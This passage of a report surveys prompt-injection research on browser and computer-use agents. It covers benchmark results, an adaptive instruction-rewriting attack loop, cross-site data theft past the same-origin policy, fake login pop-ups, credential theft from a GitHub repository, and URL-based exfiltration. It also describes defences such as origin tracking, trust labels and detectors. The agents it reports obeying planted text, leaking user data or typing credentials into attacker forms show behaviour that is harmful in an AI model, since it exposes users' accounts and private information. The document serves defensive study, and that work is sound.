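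A more demanding test needs realistic pages, a user's task for each one, and a way to tell whether the planted text caused the agent's behavior. In *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026), Chen and colleagues built 38,675 pairs of pages for this purpose. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains a planted instruction, so topic or layout can't explain a difference in how an agent behaves on them.

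The researchers, from Perplexity and Purdue University, started with pages that a commercial browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They used a detector and a set of suspicious text patterns to select 1.15 million candidates. After removing duplicates, they had three AI models judge each page twice, and kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of six votes for containing an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task.

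To protect privacy, another model replaced the names and most of the writing around each instruction with invented text, but left the instruction unchanged. People checked about a tenth of the rewritten pages. After further checks, including one that the instruction appeared in all four page views, 32,187 pairs remained. The researchers added 6,488 pairs based on an earlier collection.

These pages cover places that a public crawl rarely reaches, such as shared documents and email. More than half of the instructions are in ordinary paragraphs or in text that users posted, and few are in the invisible carriers that hold most of the instructions in Common Crawl. However, subtle instructions like the kettle review are probably scarce, because nearly all the real instructions had to be flagged by a detector or match a known pattern to be included.

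### What an attacker gains by rewriting

An attacker doesn't have to stop at the first wording. Chen and colleagues took 1,024 tasks from the collection and attacked agents based on seven different models, with up to 64 attempts per task. Each attempt had the same steps:

1. The agent works on the user's task in an isolated test environment, where the page contains the planted instruction.
2. An automated check compares the agent's answer, and any changes to files or messages, with a goal that the researchers fixed beforehand.
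3. If the attack has failed, one AI model studies the agent's actions to find out why, and another rewrites the instruction. It may change the wording, format or position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.
4. The environment returns to its starting state for the next attempt.

The first attempt used the original instruction. The table's last two columns separate attacks that change something in an application, for example by sending a message, from attacks that only change what the agent tells the user.

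| Agent's model | Original instruction | After up to 64 attempts | Goal: change application state | Goal: change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
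| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

How often an agent follows the original instructions barely predicts how well it will resist a persistent attacker. GPT-5.5 followed the fewest original instructions, but the rewritten versions succeeded against it about twice as often as against Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K2's rate was nearly as low as GPT-5.5's with the original instructions, but the highest of any model after rewriting. A company that tested its agent only with text copied from the web could easily choose the wrong model.

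Part of the rise comes simply from having more tries. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, *p* is 0.04 on the first attempt. At that rate, eight independent attempts would succeed on about 28 percent of tasks. The actual figure was 78.9 percent, so most of the early gain came from rewriting.

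The simulated attacker needed about ten attempts per task on average against Flash-Lite. It had a detailed record of each failure and could restart the test at will, which a real attacker cannot do on a stranger's computer. But a real attacker can subscribe to a popular agent and practise on a private copy of the page. The victim's agent then reads only the finished version, although it may not react exactly as the attacker's agent did.

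### Models that recognise an instruction and still follow it

Chen and colleagues tested whether models that can spot planted instructions also ignore them. They gave 15 models the same attacked pages in two separate runs. In one, the model only had to decide whether the page contained a planted instruction. In the other, it carried out the user's task and could call tools for sending email, submitting forms and opening pages.

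The models followed the instruction in 11,035 of the task runs. In 74 percent of these cases, the same model had flagged the page in the detection run. This is only slightly below the models' average detection rate for all attacked pages, which was roughly 78 percent based on their published scores. This rough comparison suggests that being able to recognise an instruction did little to stop a model from following it.

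Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the instruction on 19.7 percent of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8 percent, GPT-5.5 on 2.0 percent and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6 percent. The figure for Sonnet 5 is not directly comparable with the 2.05 percent in the table above, which includes only attacks that fully reached their goal. The comparison with detection included any response that moved towards the instruction, such as adopting a requested tone or trying to open a link. The researchers had also told the models to complete every step without pausing for confirmation, which probably made them more compliant.

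A likely reason for the mismatch is that the model is instructed to judge whether the text is hostile only in the detection run. During a task, a planted sentence can look like one more step towards what the user wants.

A model may identify a planted instruction without being prompted to and still follow it. Khodayari and colleagues found six answers in which this happened, including one in which the model switched to German as instructed. A user who sees the model point out the instruction could wrongly assume that the agent had ignored it.

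### Planted buttons and links

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* measures how often planted text leads agents away from the site they are working on. The benchmark has 18 ordinary tasks on copies of six websites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, and combines each task with 35 planted texts. These texts appear in places where users can write, such as a calendar entry or a profile. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks the planted button or link, which leads to a page the attacker controls.

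The six models clicked as instructed in 25 percent of 3,780 runs. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 13 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 43 percent. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was also fairly low, at 17 percent, but this may be partly due to limited ability, since it completed only 22 percent of the tasks without an attack. In 639 runs, an agent read the planted text and then used up its 35 steps without finishing the task.

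The wording mattered a lot. Of the five techniques the researchers used equally often, telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions worked least well, in about 15 percent of runs, and the best technique worked in about 31 percent. Nearly all the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web try to replace the model's task, often by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. Success rates for text copied from the web may therefore be low partly because the people who wrote it were unskilled.

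Attacks also succeeded more often when the planted text mentioned the user's likely task. For two tasks, the researchers changed at most a fifth of the text so that it referred, for example, to the details of a calendar event instead of "the content". Successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 runs on the calendar site and from 14 to 35 out of 210 on the food-delivery site. These samples are small. An attacker can often guess the task, since someone who plants a review of a kettle knows that visiting agents are probably comparing or buying kettles.

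Agents clicked buttons far more often than links. In a direct comparison on the email site, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked the button in 66 percent of runs and the link in 9 percent. GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each clicked the button in 46 percent and the link in 6 percent. This suggests somewhat lower risk for a shop that accepts only text in its reviews, because a customer there can't add a button.

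An attacker also doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. Attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model in the test, were the most likely to work on other models. On average, 82.5 percent of them also worked on each of the other models, compared with 39 percent of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

### Agents that control a whole computer

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer as well as a browser. The user asked for help with a job such as installing software, and the agent looked up the steps in a forum, a chat or a shared document. The attacker could write only where ordinary users can, and presented a harmful command as one of the required steps. The 864 tests combined 9 tasks, 24 attack goals and 4 variations, and each started on the page with the planted text.

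The researchers ran every test three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. By that measure, attacks succeeded in 66 percent of tests against GPT-4o, 43 percent against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 8 percent against OpenAI's Operator. The rates were 42, 22 and 0.1 percent when an attack had to work in all three runs. Much of Operator's low rate came from its requests for the user's approval. Its rate rose to 31 percent when the researchers simulated a user who approved everything.

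Agents normally worked from screenshots. Attack success usually fell when the agents also received the accessibility tree, perhaps because having the page's text in written form helped them recognise planted text.

| Agent | Screenshot only | Screenshot and accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 31.2% | 16.4% |
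| Operator, user approves everything | 30.9% | 20.7% |
| Operator | 7.6% | 8.5% |

The extra text also lowered task completion. With planted instructions on the page, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's computer-use version completed 96 percent of the users' tasks from screenshots alone and 84 percent when it also had the tree. No agent received the tree on its own, so the comparison doesn't show that a tree is safer than a screenshot.

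For newer models, the researchers chose 50 tests that had been especially successful against the earlier agents and made the agents find the page themselves. Attacks succeeded in 50 percent of these tests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 83 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50 percent against Claude Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to find the page or to finish the harmful command. Opus 4.5 seldom failed in these ways, so its greater skill made attacks more likely to succeed. Opus 4.6 was also skilled enough, but it recognised and refused the planted instruction in half of the tests.

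These rates come from a hand-picked set of difficult cases. They are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often Opus 4.5 would obey an average planted instruction.

### What the laboratories publish

AI companies publish results from their own tests in system cards, which accompany new models. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model resists prompt injection clearly better than Opus 4.8, including in browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks succeeded in none of the card's 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0 percent of cases within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent with Opus 4.8.

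The zero success rate is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a fair sample of possible attacks, 129 failed attacks in a row would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 percent. Attackers also look for whatever works, so their attacks wouldn't be a fair sample. The Decoder contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

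In an earlier card, for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate depended heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that one attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1 percent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the rate would have passed 85 percent after ten attempts. The attack must therefore have failed nearly every time in some scenarios and succeeded within a few attempts in others.

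Anthropic has also tested its Chrome extension against an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques known to be effective. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1 percent success rate and describes that as still a meaningful risk. An agent used by millions of people would encounter many planted instructions, and an attacker needs only some of them to work.

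The 30.66 percent that Chen and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 5 is compatible with what Anthropic says about the model, which is only that it resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's lower figures are for other models and products. The adaptive test also allowed 64 attempts per task, and most of its successes changed only what the agent told the user. Rates from different companies are not directly comparable, because a company that tests its own model chooses the attacks, the safeguards and the definition of success.

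### Why the rates differ so much

Attacker effort makes the largest difference. The same models on the same tasks followed the original instructions at rates of 0.5 to 4 percent and rewritten versions at rates of 31 to 95 percent. Most planted text on the public web today resembles the original instructions, but text from an attacker with a chosen target and something to gain is closer to the rewritten ones.

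The user's task matters almost as much, because an instruction has to fit what the agent is doing. Liao and colleagues changed some of their tasks so that the agent only looked up the steps and left the user to carry them out. Attack success against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 39–47 percent to zero, although GPT-4o still obeyed in 37 percent of tests. This need not conflict with the finding that changing an agent's answer is easier than making it act, because the attackers' goals differed. An agent that only looks things up has no reason to run a command on the user's computer, but an attacker can slant its answer without making it take any action. Precise requests also helped. Without approval checks, Operator's attack success rate was 41 percent when users asked in general terms and 21 percent when they gave details.

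Newer models tend to resist better, but the improvement is uneven. Opus 4.5 did worse than an older model because it was more capable. GPT-5.5 resisted the original text better than Sonnet 5 but did much worse in the rewriting test. Testing a model against an attacker who adapts is therefore a better guide to its resistance than its age or general ability.

How the agent views the page has a smaller and less consistent effect once the instruction reaches the model. In the summarising experiment, the rate was three to four times as high for plain text as for HTML, but both rates were low. Adding an accessibility tree to screenshots lowered most rates by 4 to 15 percentage points. TRAP compared screenshots, trees and HTML and found very little difference. The view matters most when it removes the instruction's carrier altogether, as a screenshot does with an HTML comment.

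None of this helps much with the kettle review, which appears in every view. A current agent will probably ignore a familiar phrase pasted into the review. A competitor who tests the review on the agents that shoppers use, and asks only for a slanted recommendation, is much more likely to succeed.

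## What can an attacker do through an agent that obeys?

When an agent obeys a planted instruction, the damage depends on what the agent can read and where it can send text. An agent that only summarises the kettle page can give its user a false answer. An agent in the user's own browser, signed in to the user's email, bank and workplace, can copy data from one of those sites and send it to the attacker. Browsers have a rule against websites taking data from one another in this way, which dates from 1995 according to the University of Washington. The rule applies to the scripts on web pages, so it does not cover the agent.

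### Why the same-origin policy doesn't stop an agent

A page's origin is the scheme (such as `https`), host name and port number in its address. Two pages share an origin only if all three match, so a shop's main site and a checkout page on a separate subdomain have different origins.

Under the same-origin policy, the browser labels each page's scripts and data with the page's origin, and lets a script read another page's data only if the labels match. If a person opens an attacker's page in one tab and a bank account in another, the attacker's script cannot read the balance. The policy also separates the advertisement on the kettle page from the shop's page around it.

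People can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another, because the same-origin policy restricts only transfers by scripts. An agent makes the same transfer without the person. It reads the first page, keeps the text in its conversation history, and types it into the second page. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read anything across origins.

The agent also has the user's logins. A website recognises a signed-in customer by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request, and an agent in the same browser usually uses the same cookies. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this as a convenience, because the agent works with the "same space, context, and data" as the user.

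### Tests on seven agentic browsers

In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how far this problem extends in real products. For their paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, they built test websites on two domains and asked the agents in seven browsers to read and use them. The table shows Atlas twice because its agent mode behaves differently.

| Browser and agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page at the user's request |
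|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | no | with permission | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas | no | only through chat memory | after switching to agent mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | yes | no | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | yes |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | yes, except passwords |

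To steal data across sites, an attacker needs an agent that reads another site's content, can send text somewhere, and obeys the planted instruction. The researchers demonstrated the whole theft on Atlas in agent mode:

1. The user opens the attacker's page, which contains a frame from another site.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. Text on the attacker's page tells the agent to include the frame's content and enter the summary into a form.
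4. The agent does so, and the form submits itself to the attacker.

The theft also worked in the other direction, with a hostile frame taking content from the page around it. This direction is more worrying because advertisements in frames are very common, whereas many sites with private data refuse to appear inside other sites' frames or appear there without the user's login.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could also read across sites and type into pages. The researchers didn't find an instruction that these three would obey, but they hadn't tried to write sophisticated ones. In their basic test, the user asked the agent to follow the page's instructions. Atlas complied and the other three refused. The Atlas result shows that the browser didn't block the data transfer once the agent had complied. It is weak evidence of how often a page could get an agent to comply without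 the user's help.

An attacker can also use the agent to act on another site, for example by submitting a form in the user's name. Claude for Chrome carries extra risk because it is a browser extension with access to every site. It ran JavaScript inside other sites' frames when the researchers asked it to. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in agent mode both read passwords that the screen showed only as dots.

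Chat memory lets content from one site affect an agent's later answers about another. Near the end of their tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked, and it combined answers from many pages it had seen earlier. In the same way, an agent could remember a false telephone number from a phishing page and give it to the user weeks later in answer to a question about their bank. The phishing page would not need to contain any instructions for the agent.

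### Vendors' responses and later tests

The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the paper calls thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply.

OpenAI's reason describes the evidence fairly, but it doesn't address the browser's design. If the model's refusal is the only barrier between two sites, anyone who later finds an instruction that works can get past it.

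A benchmark from June 2026 suggests that the barrier was still weak. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tested five agentic browsers, including Atlas and Comet, on a set of pages called SOPBench. In each run, the user first asks the agent for help on a site with private data, such as a bank, a pharmacy or an email account. The user then gives it a harmless task on another site, where the attacker has planted an instruction to write some of that data into the page. SOPBench has ten categories of private site and five of receiving site (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms). Nearly all the sites are imitations. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker asked for.

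Atlas did so in 99 of its 150 runs. Comet did so in 61 to 67 percent of its runs, depending on which of three models it used. The researchers ran both browsers by hand, only three times per pair of sites, so the rates for individual pairs are unreliable.

In repeated tests, the open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked personal data in 3 to 42 percent of runs when the receiving site was Reddit and in 81 to 100 percent when it was Google Forms. A likely reason is that forms normally ask for personal details, so another request for them looks ordinary. The attacker also controls the whole form, but only a post or comment on Reddit.

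SOPBench favours the attacker in one respect, because its planted instructions are written to extract the particular details that the agent has just handled. A real attacker would have to guess what those details are, but this may be easy, since a fake hotel booking form can include fields for a name, an address and a card number.

The researchers also found leaks without any attacker. They put a private page in a frame on another page, then asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box on the outer page. Private data appeared in the text box in every run. The user's request made this almost inevitable. No leak occurred when the agent visited the two sites one after the other without a planted instruction. Still, a user who asks for a summary may not know that the page contains a frame from another site.

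Atlas and Comet therefore still lacked a reliable barrier between sites in mid-2026. The benchmark did not include Chrome or Claude for Chrome, so it does not show whether Google and Anthropic have since changed what their agents can read.

### How small failures combine

A security team needs a way to find such routes in its own product before an attacker does. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026 by a company that audits software, offers a model for this. It divides an agentic browser into four trust zones, areas between which data should not move unchecked:

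- the chat, including the agent's conversation history and local state
- third-party servers, mainly those that run the language model
- browsing origins, meaning each website with the user's private data
- the external network, including the attacker's sites and files

Each of the agent's tools, such as one for opening pages or reading the browser history, moves data between these zones. The company sorts the unsafe movements into four kinds of violation.

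| Violation | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | external network to chat | the agent reads a hostile page or PDF |
| CTX_IN | user's sites to chat, and on to the model's servers | the agent opens the user's email |
| REV_CTX_IN | chat to user's sites or browser | the agent logs in or adds to the browsing history |
| CTX_OUT | chat to external network | the agent opens an address that contains private data |

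INJECTION alone lets an attacker change what the agent tells the user. The auditors got one agent to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They compare this to reflected cross-site scripting, in which a malicious link makes a website show the attacker's content as its own.

With CTX_OUT added, the attacker can collect what the user has told the agent. The agent puts the information into a web address and opens it, and the attacker reads the address in the server's log. A list of permitted sites doesn't fully prevent this. The auditors also leaked data by having the agent look up non-existent subdomains of a permitted site. Someone who can observe the network can see the name in the lookup even if no page exists.

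Adding CTX_IN gives the attacker access to the user's accounts. The agent opens a site where the user is signed in, reads private data and sends it out. Trail of Bits calls this functionally identical to cross-site request forgery (CSRF). In ordinary CSRF, the attacker can make the user's browser send a request, but the same-origin policy stops the attacker from reading the reply. The agent version is worse in that the agent reads the reply and can pass it on.

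An attacker can combine INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN to sign a user in to an account that the attacker owns. The auditors' page contained a login link for such an account, and an agent asked to summarise the page opened the link. This signed the user in without their knowledge, and the attacker could have seen anything the user saved there.

An attacker can sometimes steal data using only one website. The auditors sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account. When the account's owner asked the agent to summarize the latest messages, it collected contact names and pieces of other messages and sent them out. This resembles persistent cross-site scripting, where the attacker's content stays on a site and affects whoever views it. A malicious kettle review could work the same way.

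The auditors give no success rates, and they don't name the products because the vendors declined a coordinated disclosure. Their model is still useful because it lets a developer list an agent's tools, mark which violations each one allows, and see which combinations are possible without having to predict the attacker's wording.

### Fake logins and false games

An attacker can also ask the agent for the user's details instead of using the accounts it is signed in to. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on copies of 80 real web pages. Each copy had an added pop-up that gave a reason to log in before continuing, with a button that led to a fake login page. The agents had 1,175 everyday tasks, such as finding or comparing information, and a set of invented personal details to use if necessary. The attacker did not know the task or the model.

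Agents running on four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2) clicked the fake login button in an average of 93 percent of tasks and typed the personal details into the form in 86 percent. With GPT-4o in three differently built agents, the complete theft succeeded 79 percent of the time on average. All four models are well behind today's best, so current rates may be lower.

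The stolen details came from the user's own instructions and not from another website, so a rule that only separated websites would not have stopped the theft. A better safeguard is to keep passwords away from the model and let them be entered by a password manager, which can check that the address belongs to the right site.

The security company LayerX instead used a signed-in account. In a test named BioShocking, after a video game, its researchers asked six agents to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so that the agents would accept that normal rules did not apply. The last step was to copy login credentials from the user's GitHub repository. All six agents, including Atlas, Comet and the Claude extension, copied them. The credentials were in a harmless test file. LayerX reports no repeated runs and no comparison without the puzzle, so the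 test shows that the theft was possible but not how much the puzzle contributed.

LayerX reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. It says that OpenAI fixed it in Atlas and that Anthropic's patch failed. Perplexity closed the report, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. OpenAI's fix stopped this attack, but Atlas still carried private data between sites in the SOPBench tests published in June.

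### Separate sessions for the agent

The most direct defence against theft from signed-in accounts is to run the agent where the user is not signed in. Trail of Bits recommends a separate browser instance with its own cookies, history and storage. An agent that obeys a planted instruction there can still open the user's webmail address, but it gets only a login page. The separate instance removes both CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN.

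OpenAI offers something close to this in Atlas as an option called logged-out mode. It works for comparing kettles, but not for reordering from an old invoice or answering an email, which are the kinds of tasks that make an agentic browser attractive.

A user can limit the risk by signing the agent in to only one account for one task. An agent signed in only to a shop would put the user's shop account at risk, but not their bank account. The Hacker News (2026) similarly advises companies to treat the agent as another account with access to their systems and grant it only the access the task needs.

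### The origin rule on one shopping trip

For agents that must stay signed in, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the chat. The browser keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation. The agent may send requests anywhere if the list is empty, only to the listed origin if there is one, and nowhere if there are two or more, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output.

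Suppose a user wants to buy the kettle:

| Event | Origins in the chat | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for help buying a kettle | none | anywhere |
| The agent opens the kettle page and reads the planted review | the shop | the shop only |
| The agent tries to open the competitor's site named in the review | the shop | blocked |
| The agent puts the kettle in the basket | the shop | allowed |
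| The user adds a second shop's page to the chat to compare prices | both shops | none |

The rule works even if the model treats the review as entirely true. The agent can still recommend the competitor, but it cannot visit the competitor's site or send anything to its server.

The last row shows the price. The agent has both prices in front of it and can say which is lower, but it can no longer order from either shop. The user must finish the purchase or start a new chat. Applied literally, the rule also forbids an agent to:

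- search the web and then open one of the results, since Trail of Bits counts a search as several origins
- copy an appointment from webmail to a calendar on another site
- fill in a web form from an attached file, which counts as an origin of its own
- pay on a payment company's page, or even on the shop's own checkout subdomain

The rule still permits attacks that stay on one site. The planted review could ask the agent to post the customer's address as a new review, where everyone can read it. The Instagram theft could also stay on one site if the agent sent the stolen text in an Instagram message. Chat memory is another gap. If the agent remembers text from earlier conversations, a new chat isn't empty, so the browser would have to store the origins along with the memories.

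Google's design for Chrome loosens the rule to make such tasks possible. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists for each task, one of origins the agent may read and one of origins where it may also click and type. A separate component that receives no web content decides which sites are relevant. An agent could then take ingredients from a recipe site and fill a basket at a grocer's, while the user's bank stayed off both lists. Chrome would also hide from the agent any frames from unlisted origins, and would restrict model-generated addresses to known public ones so that the agent could not leak data in an address.

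The first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent could click and type. That may explain why, about two months later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Gemini reading frames from other sites. They also question how Chrome decides which sites are relevant and whether hostile input could affect the decision. Even a correct decision can allow a malicious site, because a dishonest shop is relevant to a price comparison. If the agent may type there, the shop can try to obtain whatever the agent has read on the other listed sites.

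### Asking the user

All three companies also have their agents pause before certain actions. OpenAI's agent asks before it completes a purchase, and on sensitive sites its "Watch Mode" requires the user to keep the tab open and watch. According to Parker, Chrome's agent asks for confirmation before it opens banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, pays or sends a message. Anthropic lets users grant or withdraw access site by site, and in the original design its agent asked before it published, bought or shared personal data.

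Asking the user to confirm an action can prevent a purchase or payment because the harm happens at a single visible step. It is less suited to preventing data theft, because copying text from a repository looks like ordinary reading and opening a web address looks like ordinary browsing. LayerX therefore wants agents to ask before they read from any signed-in account, and thinks one question about copying from GitHub would have stopped its attack.

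If an agent asked for approval so often, its user would soon click "yes" out of habit. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research which found that people do not reliably notice or act on security warnings. Liao and colleagues' tests of Operator showed how much protection is lost when the user approves everything.

Vendors have responded by having software do some of the checking. In one mode of Claude in Chrome, an automated check screens the agent's actions. Anthropic notes that this check can see the latest screenshot. Chrome's equivalent, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of the proposed action and can veto it if it doesn't serve the user's goal. The screenshot gives Anthropic's check more context but can also expose it to text on a hostile page. Chrome's critic isn't directly exposed to that text, but with less context it may miss a harmful action that sounds reasonable,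 such as filling in a delivery form.

Anthropic has also adjusted its limits on sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner described Claude for Chrome as blocking sensitive sites such as banks, but according to Anthropic's more recent guidance, the agent asks permission before opening financial sites. The company reports an attack success rate below 0.08 percent in its own tests, but warns that the risk is not zero.

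### Tracking where text came from

Software can ask the user fewer and better questions if it tracks where each piece of text came from. SOPBench presents a defence called SOPGuard, built into BrowserOS, that labels everything the agent reads with the page's origin. When the agent writes a summary or calculates an average, the result inherits the labels of the data used. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin and, if any differ, asks the user whether to proceed.

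On SOPBench, this reduced violations to zero and made tasks take about 2 to 6 percent longer. Zero violations means that no data crossed between sites without the user being asked, though the user could still give the wrong answer. A user who compared two kettles could then order one without a warning, as long as the text the agent typed came from the same shop or from the user.

SOPGuard's main difficulty is working out which earlier text the model used for each new sentence. Attaching every origin in the conversation to every new sentence would raise constant false alarms, so SOPGuard prompts the model to identify the text it used. The answers from GPT-5.4 and o3 closely matched those of human annotators, but the weaker GPT-5.4-mini did less well. Wang and colleagues also tried to mislead the model about the source, as an attacker could. This raised the violation rate only slightly, though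 they accept that better attacks may exist.

SOPGuard would probably not have stopped LoginTrap, because details that the user gives the agent directly carry no website's label. Its published checks cover text that the agent types into a page but not web addresses, which the Trail of Bits auditors used to send data out.

While SOPGuard tracks outgoing private data, another approach tracks incoming untrusted text and prevents it from choosing the agent's actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, 2026) describes an agent called Prudentia that labels all data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both counts as untrusted.

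The model that plans the task receives a named placeholder instead of the untrusted text. It can pass the placeholder to a tool or to a second model that has no tools. If the planner must read the text itself, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and each consequential action then needs the user's approval. Alternatively, the planner can prompt the user to endorse the text before the planner reads it. For an email that lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but it is riskier because a single mistake by the user lets the text steer everything that follows.

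The researchers tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark with planted instructions on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites. Across four models, the instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of tests. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. However, the tasks were easy to protect because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, which it could do without reading what strangers had written.

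AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, suits Prudentia less well because some of its tasks depend on untrusted text. Using o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59 percent of tasks without any approval, compared with 24 percent for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action. The researchers assume that users reject harmful actions when asked, so the comparison measures how much supervision the agent needs, not how well people supervise.

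On the kettle page, the shop's buttons could count as trusted and the customer reviews as untrusted, if the software can tell them apart. Prudentia could then put a particular kettle in the basket without reading any reviews. If the user wants the kettle with the best reviews, the second model can summarise them without being able to buy anything or open another site, but the planted review could still slant the summary.

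## Can scanners be built to find instructions aimed at agents?

Scanners can find many planted instructions. In one recent comparison, where half of the test pages contained an instruction, the best detector caught about 98 percent of those pages. On the open web, where such pages are rare, nearly all of that detector's alarms would be false. A scanner's usefulness therefore depends on where someone runs it and what happens after an alarm.

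### Phrase matching

The simplest scanner searches for wording typical of planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues built their list of nearly 4,000 phrases by splitting known attacks into parts, such as a verb ("ignore", "forget") and its object ("instructions", "commands"), and swapping in alternatives. Searching a billion pages for each phrase separately would take far too long, so they used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which merges the phrases into one search tree and checks for all of them in a single pass through each page.

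The phrases matched 20,350 pages in the public crawl, and 9,676 of these contained a real instruction. The other half or so were false alarms, but there were only about nine of these per million pages searched. The share of real instructions was lower by site, at 285 of the 999 matched hosts.

Phrase matching misses rewordings, instructions in languages the list doesn't cover, and polite requests such as the kettle review. An attacker can also test their wording against a published list before using it. A list of a few dozen templates would cover most of the instructions the researchers found, but not the wording their search missed.

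### Comparing the code with the screen

A scanner can also look for text that reaches the agent but not the person. Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, describe a browser extension that does this before the agent's model receives the page:

1. It goes through the document tree and picks out each piece of text.
2. It asks the browser for the text's computed style, which is the result of all the page's CSS rules together.
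3. It blocks the page if the text is almost fully transparent or its letters have almost no size.
4. It passes any other text to a small language model built into Chrome, which judges whether the text is malicious.

This check takes a fraction of a millisecond, compared with about 288 milliseconds for a larger model on a server. But it stopped only 89 attacks in a test that included about 240 attacks hidden by CSS. One likely reason is that some of these hid their text in other ways, such as placing it behind another element.

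Real pages would cause the same difficulty. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,703 hidden instructions in page elements. Of these, 1,358 used tiny letters and 20 used transparency, so rules for those two methods would catch about half at most. These instructions were on no more than 14 of the 139 affected hosts, so the rules would miss most affected sites. Low-contrast text and text outside the visible window were more widespread, but rules for these also flag some readable text.

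A builder can avoid judging hidden text by removing all of it before the model reads the page. Lan and Kaul state the underlying principle that an agent should not reason over content its user cannot see. Like a person, the agent would then have to click to see the kettle's delivery terms. It would also lose some text meant for screen readers, and it would still read the visible review.

### Classifiers

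A classifier is a model that reads a page and decides whether it contains a planted instruction. A company can ask a general language model to do this or train a smaller model to do it. Chen and colleagues compared both approaches on 18,350 pages from *BrowseSafe++*, half of which contained a planted instruction.

Their main measure, F1, combines two others. Recall is the share of attacked pages that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really contain an attack. F1 is their harmonic mean:

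*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

A detector that flagged every page would have perfect recall but only 50 percent precision on this test, for an F1 of about 67 out of 100. The table gives F1 first and the false-positive rate in brackets.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 (1.35%) | 93.26 (7.40%) | 92.98 (5.77%) |
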